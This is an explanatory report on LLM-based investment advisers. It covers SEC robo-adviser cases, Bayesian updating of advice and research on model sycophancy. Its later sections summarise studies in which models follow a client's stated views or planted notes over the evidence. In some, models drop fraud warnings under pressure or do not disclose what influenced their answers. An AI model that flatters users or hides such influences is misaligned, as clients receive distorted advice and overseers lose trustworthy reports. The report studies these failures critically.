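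The SEC's enforcement director said in ai-CIO's *AXA Rosenberg Settles With SEC, Paying $242 Million for Hiding Computer Glitch* (2011) that quantitative managers frequently isolate their models from compliance staff to protect trade secrets. Firms that rent an LLM have a similar problem, but they cannot solve it by reorganising because another company develops the model.

### Cases about conflicts and claims to use AI

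In June 2022, Charles Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, the largest sum paid over a robo-adviser, after the SEC found that they had not told robo-advice clients how Schwab decided the amount of cash in their portfolios. Schwab's own analysis showed that the cash would leave clients worse off in most market conditions, and its bank profited from lending it out. A similar conflict of interest could affect updates if a service that earned more when clients stayed invested set its software to send fewer recommendations to sell.

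The SEC's cases about AI have mostly concerned "AI washing", or false claims to use it. In March 2024 it settled with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Stanley thinks these cases changed little, since the SEC could have brought almost the same cases against advisers who falsely claimed to pick shares with a Ouija board. The cases do not address what a language model told a client, or whether it should later have told the client something different.

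### What the cases require

The enforcement cases support three rules for a firm that monitors clients' investments with software:

- Do the monitoring you advertise, for every client who was promised it.
- Tell clients if you reduce its frequency or change the terms that govern it.
- Repair a known fault in the model promptly, and tell the clients it affected.

The SEC settled these cases, so no court tested its reasoning, and the firms did not admit the findings. The SEC relied mainly on an antifraud provision that requires only negligence in its cases against Wealthfront, Betterment and AXA Rosenberg, so a firm can violate it without meaning to deceive anyone.

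A false statement about monitoring can break these rules even when it does little harm. If a service promised daily checks to the client with the chip shares but quietly switched to checking every other day, it would have noticed the October fall at most one trading day late. That delay hardly matters for a house purchase in 18 months, but the firm would still have made a false statement. A firm that openly offered only quarterly checks would satisfy these rules, although it might still fall short of its duty to monitor.

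The cases also do not settle how much advice should change when the evidence does. The SEC could compare each system with a standard the firm had set, such as a daily scan or the intended weight for industry risk. Suppose instead that an LLM-based adviser ran its promised check, saw that chip shares had fallen 15%, and recommended selling $5,000 of them when a competent adviser would have recommended selling $40,000. The firm would have kept its promise to monitor, and no programmer would have made an error.

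A client might argue that the model's tendency to change its advice too little was a known fault. This would reasonably extend the Two Sigma case if the firm's own tests had revealed the tendency and the firm had not addressed it. The argument would be weak if the firm had never tested for it, although the SEC could then ask why it hadn't.

### How robo-advisers behaved in market shocks

On 24 June 2016, the morning after the UK voted to leave the European Union, Betterment suspended trading for about two and a half hours to avoid bad prices in an unsettled market. According to press reports at the time, it had told the advisers who used its platform, but not its retail customers. The pause may well have saved clients money, and Wealthfront's decision to keep trading was also defensible. But many clients did not know that their adviser had a policy of halting trades. When the SEC's staff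 issued their guidance eight months later, they used a trading halt as an example of an override that a firm should describe.

On 5 February 2018, the Dow Jones index fell 4.6% and the websites of both Betterment and Wealthfront went down for some users. An adviser that communicates only through an app cannot tell clients anything when the app fails, and the app is most likely to fail when they all try to check it at once.

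The crash of 2020 was a better test of the rules themselves. American shares fell by about a third between 19 February and 23 March, then regained their earlier peak by August. A robo-adviser that rebalanced to a fixed target bought shares as prices fell and benefited from the recovery. Scalable Capital, a German firm, used software that kept each portfolio's estimated risk of loss below a limit the client had chosen. The software sold shares when prices became more volatile, and clients missed much of the rebound.

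Both kinds of system worked as designed, but they responded in opposite ways to the same market. If prices had kept falling, the sales would have helped Scalable's clients. The quick recovery was also partly luck for any client who needed the money on a fixed date. The enforcement cases cannot show which design was right, because each firm could have described its rules accurately and followed them.

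Che-Wei Liu, Mochen Yang and Ming-Hui Wen found that investors who used a robo-adviser lost less in the 2020 crash than investors who made their own decisions. This is encouraging, but people who choose a robo-adviser may differ from those who do not. The finding also concerns returns, and a client can earn a good return without ever learning that the reasons for holding a portfolio have changed.

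### Why the precedents only partly fit LLMs

*Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes robo-advisers' recommendations as consistent because they come from transparent, rule-based procedures. Investigators can therefore read the code to find a fault, as an AXA Rosenberg employee did when he traced odd results to a missing conversion. They can also reconstruct what should have happened, as consultants did when they estimated the error's effect on each account, month by month, to calculate what the firm owed.

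An LLM has no line of code that determines when to sell chip shares, so nobody can find a bad rule by reading its code. Its answer can change with the client's wording or the model version, and sometimes even when the prompt is identical, as in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues. If the developer has withdrawn the version a client used in September, the firm may be unable to run it again.

This difference is easy to exaggerate. AXA Rosenberg's code was readable in principle, but only a small group had full access to it, and the error remained in it for two years. An LLM-based adviser that stored its prompts, data and model versions could rerun a question a hundred times, if that model version was still available, and report how often the answer was "hold". This would show whether the September reply was typical, but not what it should have been, which the firm would need to know before compensating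 the client.

Robo-advisers have faced version changes before. Some rent their software from another company and cannot modify the code, and many of these told the SEC's examiners that the supplier notified them of changes, according to Dechert. An LLM-based adviser could ask its model's developer for the same notice. But a notice that the model has changed does not show how its advice on chip shares will differ, so the firm would have to test that itself.

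The precedents fit best where an LLM service relies on ordinary software. The program that starts a monthly check, fetches prices and sends a notification follows fixed rules, whichever model writes the message. If that program never ran for the client with the chip shares, the case would look much like Betterment's. If it ran but the model read the news and wrongly concluded that the client should hold, a regulator would have to decide what the October evidence required in order to judge that conclusion.

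## When market evidence has changed enough to change advice

New market evidence is material if it would change the recommendation of a competent adviser who knew the client. A regulator needs to apply this test to judge whether an LLM-based adviser should have changed its advice. American securities law has a more general test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A 15% fall in chip shares in one month would easily pass that general test. It would probably not change the advice to a 25-year-old with 5% of their pension in those shares, but it could well change the advice to someone about to buy a house.

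An adviser's beliefs can shift gradually before the advice needs to change. An adviser who thinks slightly less of chip shares than a week ago may still recommend the same holding, because selling can trigger taxes and dealing costs. Unchanged advice therefore does not prove that the adviser ignored the news. But small changes can add up, so the adviser should compare today's evidence with the evidence on the date of the advice. Software that compared each week only with the one before, and ignored any fall below 5%, could miss ten weekly falls of 4% in a row, which would reduce the holding's value by about a third.

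### Four kinds of change

| What has changed | Example | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about a product | The issuer commits fraud, raises its fees or becomes insolvent | Verify it, then review the advice to every client who holds the product |
| The risk of the holdings | Daily price swings double | Check whether the client could still bear a bad outcome |
| The expected return of a market | A year of poor returns | Adjust the forecast slightly, and rarely trade on that alone |
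| The client's own position | A loss leaves the client with less to spare | Work out how much more the client can lose, and ask whether their plans have changed |

These changes differ in urgency and in how many clients they affect. Fraud is urgent for everyone who holds the product. An increase in a fund's annual fee from 0.2% to 0.7% is just as certain, but it costs a client with $10,000 only $50 a year, so the adviser can mention it at the next review. A loss that threatens one client's house purchase may be trivial for another client who holds the same shares.

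One event can cause several of these changes. The autumn fall in chip shares made them look riskier, gave a little evidence about their future returns and shrank the client's house fund. It was not in itself new information about any product. But Nvidia fell far more than Broadcom in November, so an adviser should check whether something happened at a particular company before treating a client's loss as part of a general market fall.

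### Bayesian updating when an auditor resigns

Bayesian updating is a method for changing a belief by the right amount. It combines how likely a claim was before the news arrived with how much more likely the news is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a client holds bonds from an issuer with a 2% chance of being insolvent, and then the issuer's auditor resigns. Assume, for illustration, that auditors are 20 times more likely to resign from an insolvent issuer than from a sound one.

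Out of 1,000 issuers like this, 20 are insolvent and 980 are sound. If auditors resign from 40% of the insolvent issuers and 2% of the sound ones, there will be 8 resignations at insolvent issuers and about 20 at sound ones. The chance that this issuer is insolvent is therefore about 8 in 28, or 29%. The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after the news = odds before × likelihood ratio = (2 / 98) × 20 = 40 / 98

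Odds of 40 to 98 are a probability of 40/138, which is again 29%.

The issuer is still probably sound, though an adviser who forgot how rare insolvency is might conclude that it was almost certainly insolvent. But a 29% chance of insolvency is far too high for money that has to pay for a house, so the advice should change. This conclusion does not depend much on the figure of 20. If a resignation were only five times as likely at an insolvent issuer as at a sound one, the chance of insolvency would still rise from 2% to 9%.

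### Bayesian updating when a market falls

For a quantity such as a market's expected return, the method gives a weighted average of the old estimate and the new observation:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (observed return − old estimate), where w = u² / (u² + v²)

Here u is the uncertainty of the old estimate and v is the market's yearly volatility, both as standard deviations. In a bell curve, about two-thirds of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the average.

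Suppose an adviser expects shares to return 5% a year more than cash, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and the yearly volatility of shares is 16%. Over the next year, shares fall by 20% relative to cash. The weight on that year is 4/(4 + 256), or about 1.5%. The return was 25 points worse than expected, and 1.5% of 25 is about 0.4, so the estimate drops from 5% to 4.6%.

The adjustment is small because bad years are common even in markets with good long-run returns. In this example, a 20% fall is only about 1.5 times as likely if the true expected return is zero as it is if the return is 5%, whereas the auditor's resignation had a likelihood ratio of 20.

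It takes a very long record to learn much about expected returns. If annual volatility is 16%, the standard error of the average return after T years is 16/√T percentage points. A 5% premium over cash is at least two standard errors from zero only when 2 × 16/√T is no more than 5, which takes about 41 years. *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (Merton, 1980) shows that more frequent observation does not help, because accuracy depends only on the length of the record. Software that checks prices every second for a year therefore can't estimate the expected return any more accurately than someone who checks only on the first and last days.

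Merton also fitted three simple models of expected returns to American data from 1926 to 1978. Their average estimates ranged from 8.3% to 12.0% a year above the interest rate, and he thought even 52 years of actual returns were unlikely to rule out any of the three.

### What the return record leaves out

The 0.4-point calculation assumes that the expected return is constant and that the adviser learns about it only from past returns. But a fall in price can raise the expected return. If a share costs $100 and investors expect it to be worth $110 in a year, its expected return is 10%. If the price falls to $95 and they still expect $110, the expected return rises to almost 16%. If the price falls to $95 because they now expect only $104.50, the expected return is still 10%.

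Past returns may therefore not even show whether the estimate should rise or fall. In *Predictive Systems*, Pástor and Stambaugh (2008) show that this depends on the correlation between surprise returns and changes in expected returns. They consider the correlation most likely negative, meaning that prices tend to drop when investors start to require higher returns. In their example, an investor in January 2000 believes that changes in expected returns explain 72% of the variance in surprise returns. This investor would give returns from the most recent decade a negative weight and those from the previous four decades a positive one, treating the 1990s boom as a reason to expect less from shares. Their evidence is about the whole American market, and a fall in one industry, such as chips, may be more likely to reflect worse prospects for its companies.

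The calculation also assumes constant volatility, although volatile periods tend to cluster. Merton's figures imply that the volatility of American shares was about 21% a year from mid-1926 to mid-1930, 46% over the next four years and 24% over the four after that. Volatility can be measured fairly quickly, unlike expected returns. Merton calculated that daily data can be used to estimate variance, the square of volatility, about 19 times as precisely as annual data over the same period.

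A change in volatility can affect advice much more than a change in the expected return above cash (the premium). A standard formula sets the share of a portfolio in the market at the premium divided by the product of the investor's risk aversion and the variance of returns. With a premium of 5%, volatility of 16% and a typical risk aversion of 2.5, the share is 78%. Lowering the premium to 4.6% reduces it to 72%, but raising volatility to 24% reduces it to 35%. The reduction would be smaller if expected returns rose along with risk, as two of Merton's models assume, but a higher expected return does little to help a client who cannot afford the loss.

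### How far advice should move with the news

Advisers also have evidence other than returns, such as company earnings. Graeber, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Huge If True*, explain why forecasts should not change in proportion to the size of the news. Investors are unsure how much a dollar of unexpected earnings adds to a company's value. If earnings beat forecasts by 1% of the share price, the company is probably worth a little more. If they beat forecasts by 100% of the share price, an investor should suspect a one-off gain, because companies rarely change so much in value overnight. Each additional dollar of surprise should therefore change the forecast a lot when the surprise is small and very little when it is large.

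Graeber and colleagues studied nearly 250,000 earnings announcements by American companies and found that the share prices of harder-to-value companies responded more to small surprises and less to large ones. They found no sign that these differences reversed or continued afterwards, as they would if investors had been making a mistake. A test that required an LLM-based adviser to respond in proportion to the size of the news would therefore penalise some correct reasoning.

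People do misjudge the strength of evidence, however. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was to have come from each. People treated the card as twice as strong a piece of evidence as it was when the decks were nearly identical, and responded too little when the decks were very different. Prices of S&P 500 index options over about 20 years showed a similar pattern. Traders' beliefs about where the index would be months later changed too much, but the excess disappeared in the last two weeks before an option expired.

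If clients behave the same way, they will tend to overreact to a bad year in the market and underreact to an auditor's resignation. The comparison is not exact, because the theory assumes that people know which conclusion the news supports, and that can be uncertain after prices fall.

### Giving a market view the right weight

The Black-Litterman method lets a market view, such as the client's belief in AI shares, influence a portfolio without dominating it. Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed it at Goldman Sachs because standard portfolio software turned small changes in forecasts into huge trades. *The Intuition Behind Black-Litterman Model Portfolios* (He and Litterman, 1999) gives an example with seven national stock markets. An investor first forecasts a 7% return in every market, then raises the forecast for Germany by 2.5 points and lowers those for France and the UK by the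 same amount. The software then recommends a French holding of −94.8%, which means borrowing and selling French shares worth almost as much as the whole portfolio.

As Black and Litterman (1991), in *Global Asset Allocation With Equities, Bonds, and Currencies*, explain, their method starts from the expected returns at which investors together would be content to hold the whole market as it stands. The user then adds views and says how confident they are in each. With one investment and one view, the calculation has the same form as the earlier one:

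blended forecast = market forecast + k × (view − market forecast), where k = u² / (u² + c²)

The uncertainty of the market forecast is u, and the uncertainty of the view is c.

Suppose the market forecast for chip shares is 8% a year, with an uncertainty of 4 points, and the client expects 20%. If the client's view is as reliable as the market forecast, c is also 4 and the blended forecast is 14%. If c is 12, the view gets a weight of one tenth and the forecast is 9.2%. In both cases the portfolio holds a higher proportion of chip shares than the market does, and the difference grows with the client's optimism and with the confidence placed in the view. A view that the market forecast already implies does not change the portfolio, as He and Litterman note. The belief that AI will be very important is therefore a reason to buy more chip shares only if the client has grounds for thinking that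 other investors have underestimated its importance.

The method's weakness is that the user chooses c. If a chatbot inferred c from how certain the client sounded, an overconfident client would end up with a large holding. *Deconstructing Black-Litterman* (2012), by Michaud, Esch and Michaud, makes a similar criticism in its subtitle, "How to Get the Portfolio You Already Knew You Wanted". They work for an investment firm and have their own optimisation method, but the concern is fair. An adviser should set c from the evidence behind a view and the record of similar forecasts.

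The problem remains when a language model supplies the views. *LLM-Enhanced Black-Litterman Portfolio Optimization* (2025) describes a system that queries models several times for each share's expected return and uses the answers as views, with a level of confidence attached. If that confidence came only from how closely the answers agreed, it would measure the model's consistency rather than its accuracy, since a model could repeat the same bad forecast.

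The Black-Litterman model also combines only forecasts of returns. Its formula does not include the date of the house purchase, so the adviser has to limit the client's risk separately.

### The cost of acting on too much news

The best-known evidence against frequent changes is Barber and Odean's *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), a study of 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year after costs, compared with 18.5% for those that traded least and 17.9% for the market. Before costs, the two groups earned about the same, so trading costs explain most of the gap between them.

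Trading is now much cheaper, and many American brokers charge no commission on shares, so an investor who traded as often today would probably lose less to trading costs, but would still face taxes and the risk of poor choices. *The Value of Information* (2026) summarises research on both. Individual investors in Taiwan lost about 2.3% of the stock market's value each year from 1995 to 1999. Buying shares that did worse than the ones they sold accounted for 0.6 percentage points of this, and the rest came from commissions, taxes and bad market timing. In the United States, individuals tended to buy attention-grabbing shares that then performed poorly. An LLM-based adviser that searched the news every morning and suggested a trade in response might encourage the same habit.

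It is less clear how much ordinary fund investors lose by buying and selling at the wrong times. *Mind the Gap 2026*, a study by Ptak (2026) for the research company Morningstar, estimates that the average dollar in American funds earned 8.7% a year over the decade to the end of 2025, while the funds returned 9.9%. Ptak advises investors to limit ad hoc trading in response to recent events. He also warns that the gap of 1.2 percentage points is not proof of bad decisions, since someone who invests part of every pay cheque can also have a gap.

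Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*, re-examined the same measure and put the cost of poor timing at only 0.10% a year. They argue that most of the gap arises because people put money into funds that have already done well. Riley (2026), in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?*, illustrates this with random fund returns. Investors who chased past winners would show a large gap because they missed the earlier gains, but chasing winners would not affect their later returns. This is a convincing objection to treating the full 1.2 points as the cost of reacting to news. The 0.10% estimate is an average over all fund investors, so people who trade heavily in a few shares could still lose much more.

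The evidence supports a presumption against trading just because a market forecast has changed slightly. It does not show that a client should ignore an insolvency or keep money in shares when a bill is due. Barber and Odean accept that the need for cash and the wish to control risk explain some trading.

### When waiting is expensive

Patience is good advice for someone who has decades to invest, can keep earning and can wait for a recovery. But a client who must pay on a fixed date may have to sell at that day's price. The long-run average return is then of little use, because the client will get only one outcome from a wide range.

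A concentrated holding is another reason to act. In the capital asset pricing model, the theory behind Black-Litterman's market forecast, investors earn a higher expected return only for risk that an investment shares with the whole market, not for risk they could remove by spreading their money. A client with most of their savings in one industry may be taking a lot of extra risk without a higher expected return. Spreading the money more widely can reduce that risk even if the adviser has no opinion on which industry will do best.

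The main objection to acting after a fall is that the client sells at a low price and may miss the recovery, as Scalable Capital's clients largely did in 2020. An adviser who does this after every fall could also trade far too often. The objection is weaker for a single cut from an oversized holding to one whose losses the client can bear, particularly if the adviser sets the rule for it in advance.

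### How this applies to the client with the chip shares

If chip shares had an expected return of 8% a year at the start of October, with an uncertainty of 4 points and volatility of 40%, applying the updating formula to the next two months, when they fell 25%, lowers the estimate by only about 0.3 points, to 7.7%. An adviser who started the year with the same assumptions and used the whole record to the end of November would have raised the estimate, also only slightly, because the index was still up 33% on the year.

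Now return to the client who could afford to lose $10,000 and kept only $30,000 in chip shares. By the end of November the holding is worth $22,500, the purchase is about 16 months away, and a further fall of 11% would use up the $2,500 that the client can still afford to lose. If percentage changes in price follow a bell curve, as standard models assume, the chance that the shares will be at least that much lower on the purchase date is:

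| Expected return | Volatility | Chance of being at least 11% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 40% | 40% |
| 7.7% | 40% | 41% |
| 20% | 40% | 29% |
| 8% | 30% | 32% |

The change in the forecast makes almost no difference. Even if the client is right to expect 20% a year, the client has a 29% chance of a loss they cannot afford. An adviser can therefore recommend a smaller holding without first winning an argument about the future of AI.

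The September advice allowed for a fall of a third. By the same rule, the remaining $2,500 allows a holding of at most $7,500, so the adviser should recommend selling $15,000 of chip shares and keeping the proceeds somewhere safe, such as a savings account. At an expected return of 8%, selling means giving up about $1,600 over the 16 months, less the interest on the savings, and the client would miss a gain of $5,000 if chip shares rose by a third. But another fall of a third would cost the client $2,500 instead of $7,500.

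The client who kept all $60,000 in chip shares has already lost $15,000. If this client could also afford to lose only $10,000, the rule allows no chip shares. The house purchase and the concentration were already good reasons to sell in September, so the adviser would be correcting a mistake more than responding to the market.

That recommendation could still change if the client can buy the house only with the full $100,000. The shares have to rise by a third to restore that sum, and on the original assumptions they have about a 26% chance of being at that level on the purchase date. Holding them would give this client a better chance of buying the house than selling, which would leave almost none. Most buyers could choose a cheaper house, borrow more or wait, and for them holding the shares would put another large part of the deposit at risk. The adviser has to ask the client which of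 these is possible, because market data cannot show it.

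## Models that agree with the client's market view

An adviser does not have to decide whether AI shares will rise before telling the client with the chip shares to sell some of them. An LLM that adopts the client's forecast may never give that advice, because the forecast makes the October fall look like a chance to buy more.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour what the user believes or wants over what the evidence supports. A sycophantic model gives the client's view too much weight in the earlier formula for blending forecasts. In that example, it might forecast 14% a year for chip shares because the client sounded sure, when the client's reasons justified only 9.2%.

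### Agreement that is not sycophantic

A model can change its answer after hearing from the client and still be reasoning correctly. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, assumes that a user's statement may contain valid evidence. For example, a model has reason to think better of a chip company if the client mentions that the company has just raised its earnings forecast, but not if the client only repeats "I'm certain."

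Legitimate personalisation is also different from agreeing with the client's market view. The house purchase and the client's attitude to loss should change the recommendation because they are facts about the client, not beliefs about the market. Courtesy affects only the wording, so a service can reply that many investors share the client's optimism and still recommend selling $15,000 of chip shares.

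Some models also lean towards optimism whatever the client thinks. Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, had Mistral-7B-Instruct reply to posts about individual companies from r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum for retail investors, and compared its replies with those people had posted. A language model estimated the probability that the share would rise, first from the post alone and then from the post with a reply. The AI replies raised this probability by about 3 percentage points on average, while the human replies lowered it by about 23. The AI replies were more bullish than the human ones even when the post was bearish, so agreement alone cannot explain the gap.

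Mistral-7B is a small, old model, and the forum's users may be unusually scornful of one another's ideas. The study still shows why a test needs more than one client. A bullish model and a sycophantic model would both encourage the client with the chip shares, but only the sycophantic one would give a pessimistic answer to a client who expected a crash. A paired-client test distinguishes them by giving a system the same evidence and client facts twice and changing only the stated market view.

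### How training on approval can produce it

Developers first train a model to predict text. They then usually train it further on human judgments, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model writes several replies to the same message.
2. People compare the replies and mark which they prefer.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences.
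4. They adjust the first model so that its replies earn higher predicted scores.

If the people in step 2 even slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly and the LLM learns to agree. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering adviser. Investment questions seem especially prone to it, because a person comparing two replies about chip shares cannot wait a year to see which was right.

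User approval may not fully explain why models agree with a client's market view. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave multiple-choice questions from many subjects to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied who made it. The models followed the user's claim somewhat more often than a neutral third party's, but followed experts, reference works and lookup tools far more often than either. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually chose the source's.

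In one condition, the researchers also told the models that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect as when the user would see it. This does not rule out approval training as a cause, because a habit created by that training could persist even when the user will not see the answer. But the result fits the researchers' view that sycophancy is mostly a fault in a model's useful ability to revise its answers when it receives new information.

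In one of the comparisons, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, against 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. On half the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user or source then supported the right answer. Instructions warning the models against sycophancy lowered both rates. A firm that used such instructions to stop its model from agreeing with clients might also make it slower to accept evidence that should change its advice, such as a good reason for a fall in chip shares.

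### Preferences that oppose the right answer

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, April 2026) reports the most detailed test in finance. The researchers, who work for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, tested eight models on two sets of questions about company filings. FinanceBench supplies the relevant documents, while Finance Agent requires the model to find them with software tools.

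The researchers applied open pressure in two ways. In a rebuttal, the user rejected the model's answer, whether or not it was right, and asked it to try again. In a contradiction, the user also proposed a specific wrong answer. The researchers then applied less direct pressure by adding a note about the user's beliefs, habits or past work that pointed away from the right answer. Another LLM wrote these notes, with instructions to make them realistic and likely to sway an assistant.

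The table gives the percentage of FinanceBench questions each model answered correctly. It omits Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which the paper reports two different figures with opposing preferences.

| Model | No pressure | Contradiction | Opposing preference | Opposing preference, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 83% | 84% | 47% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% | 71% |
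| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% | 61% |
| GLM-4.7 | 81% | 70% | 27% | 58% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 76% | 27% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 66% | 32% | 65% |

Contradiction did not affect GPT-5.2's score but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 20 points. Opposing preferences lowered every model's score. Extra text alone does not explain these drops, because all seven models scored between 80% and 85% when given notes about harmless preferences, such as a liking for brief answers. The results were less uniform on the harder Finance Agent questions, where GPT-5.2 fell from 67% to 52% and Claude Opus 4.5 did not fall.

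Some of the "preferences" would deserve respect in an ordinary office. In one note, the user's team uses a simplified formula to calculate how long Amazon takes to pay its suppliers. A model that used this formula was wrong by the benchmark's standard, but an analyst on that team might have been annoyed by any other formula. Another note is closer to plain pressure. In it, an analyst who can approve or reject AI tools for the whole department has repeatedly corrected AI systems for putting the growth rate of Palantir, a software company, above 18%.

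Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured how often the models disclosed that the personal information had affected their answers. The acknowledgement rate is the share of all answers that included this disclosure. A second measure is the share of wrong answers that lacked it. With opposing preferences on FinanceBench, GPT-5.2 acknowledged the influence in 26% of all its answers and did not acknowledge it in 76% of its wrong ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 49% and 58%.

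When GPT-5.2 instead received the note as the result of a call to a memory tool, its accuracy recovered to 79%, but it failed to acknowledge the note's influence in 90% of the remaining errors, which made them harder to spot.

Zhao and colleagues regard a wrong answer as nearly the best outcome if it comes with an acknowledgement of what influenced it, because the firm can then see and monitor the influence. That is fair for a team with its own formula, but too generous for a client buying a house, who would need to understand the acknowledgement, see that it undermined the advice, and ask again.

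The filter in the last column is a separate LLM that removes biased preferences before the main model sees them. It recovered about half of the lost accuracy for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and somewhat more for Gemini 3 Pro. Filtering would be harder for an investment service, because it has to delete "believes AI shares will keep rising" from the evidence and keep "is buying a house in 18 months". In another experiment, the researchers kept the note but gave it a reliability score of 0.05, against 0.95 for the documents. This raised accuracy from 55% to 83% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 49% to 65% for GPT-5.2, but did not help GPT-5 Nano. A real service would not know in advance which information is bad, as the researchers did, but it does know which statements are the client's own forecasts and could store them labelled as such, with a date.

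### Enthusiasm for a fraud

In another experiment from April 2026, an investor's enthusiasm had almost no effect on the models. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, asked seven models to assess twelve investments, from an index fund to a private fund claiming 40% a year with almost no volatility. The investor either asked neutrally for an honest assessment or was already keen to invest. In the next two messages the investor pressed harder, for example by claiming to have done the research or citing other people who had invested. Powdthavee ran each combination of model, investment and opening message 20 times, for a total of 3,360 conversations.

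GPT-4o scored the warnings from 0 to 5, where 5 is an unambiguous warning of fraud. For the six fraudulent or highly suspicious investments, first replies to neutral investors averaged 4.57, and first replies to keen investors averaged 4.64. Models that had declined to endorse an investment later reversed themselves in only 9 of 3,350 observations.

The models responded differently to pressure. GPT-4o mini's warnings initially scored 4.37 and fell by an average of 2.33 points after the first round of pressure. In one conversation, it dropped the warning and offered a checklist for going ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash warned slightly more strongly under the same pressure.

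Powdthavee also asked 1,201 American adults to play the adviser. They initially endorsed the fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time, whereas the models never did. The participants were lay people, so the result does not show that an LLM beats a licensed adviser. The models also endorsed the legitimate low-risk investments, such as the index fund, only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the participants, so some of the models' success with frauds may come from a general reluctance to endorse any investment.

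The client's chip shares are legal but unsuitable for this client, so they are closer to Powdthavee's middle group of risky but legitimate products. The models' warnings differed much more for that group, averaging 1.93 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.60 for Claude.

### How both results can be right

Models can easily resist a client's view in cases of fraud, because a return of 40% a year without a losing month is not credible on any reading of the evidence, and developers train models to avoid helping with serious harm. Powdthavee suggests that this safety training overrides their tendency to agree when the danger is plain. Questions about filings have reference answers, but many depend on a choice of method, and the injected notes gave a plausible-looking reason to choose a different one. A forecast for chip shares is more open to dispute than a case of fraud or a question about filings.

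The form of the pressure also differed. Powdthavee's investors argued openly. GPT-5.2 also resisted open argument in Zhao and colleagues' test, and lost accuracy only when the pressure came from a note about the user. A message saying "you're wrong" gives the model a reason to check its answer, while a line in a client profile looks like, and often is, information an adviser should use.

A service with memory will store many such lines. If it saved "believes AI shares will keep rising" in September, that line may still be in the model's input in November, after a 25% fall, even if the client hasn't mentioned it since. Neither study tested how models respond to a market view that a client has held for months while the evidence moved against it. Zhao and colleagues gave models one task at a time, and Powdthavee's conversations ended after three exchanges.

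### What agreeing chatbots do to investors

A sycophantic reply harms the client only if it changes what the client does or prevents a change that better advice would have caused. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 people and 30 tasks, including dividing money between a savings account and a share fund, and forecasting the American stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, some then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, and everyone made a final choice.

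The chatbot was sycophantic, in that about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who talked to it ended up further from their initial leaning than people who did not. Talking to it narrowed the gap between people with opposing leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, and the effect did not differ significantly between financial and other tasks. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

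The likely reason is that the other 38% of the considerations were often ones the user had overlooked. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of agreeing considerations rose to 77% and the moderating effect disappeared, though people still did not become more extreme than those without a chatbot. This is good evidence against the claim that any sycophancy makes any decision worse. It is weaker evidence about a client who has believed in AI shares for a year, because a leaning formed minutes ago is easier to shift than a conviction.

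People can also steer a neutral chatbot into agreeing with them. In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) gave 374 people an investment task with either a search engine, a chatbot or no source of information. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to stay in it. They also used it to confirm and strengthen beliefs that the researchers had induced, even though the chatbot was not biased. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, and newer models may be harder to steer.

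Chatbots can also make beliefs more accurate. Ross, Lo and their MIT colleague So built one to correct financial misconceptions. MIT IDE, the university's digital economy initiative, reports that they saw a significant and lasting shift away from those misconceptions. Unlike a misconception, however, a forecast has no known correction.

### Can agreement mislead a perfectly rational client?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, argue that a user who reasons flawlessly can still become almost certain of something false. Their argument is a mathematical model with five premises:

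1. The user is unsure which of two claims is true and updates by Bayes' rule, the method used earlier for the auditor's resignation.
2. In each round the user states an opinion, and states each claim as often as they currently believe it. A user who is 70% confident voices that claim 70% of the time.
3. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence and mentions one. With probability π it chooses what will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it chooses at random and reports truthfully.
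4. The user assumes that the chatbot always chooses at random.
5. Everything the user learns comes through the chatbot.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted the users who became at least 99% confident of the false claim. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. The proportion rose with π and reached half when the chatbot always sought to please, because it could then invent evidence and the user learned nothing about the world.

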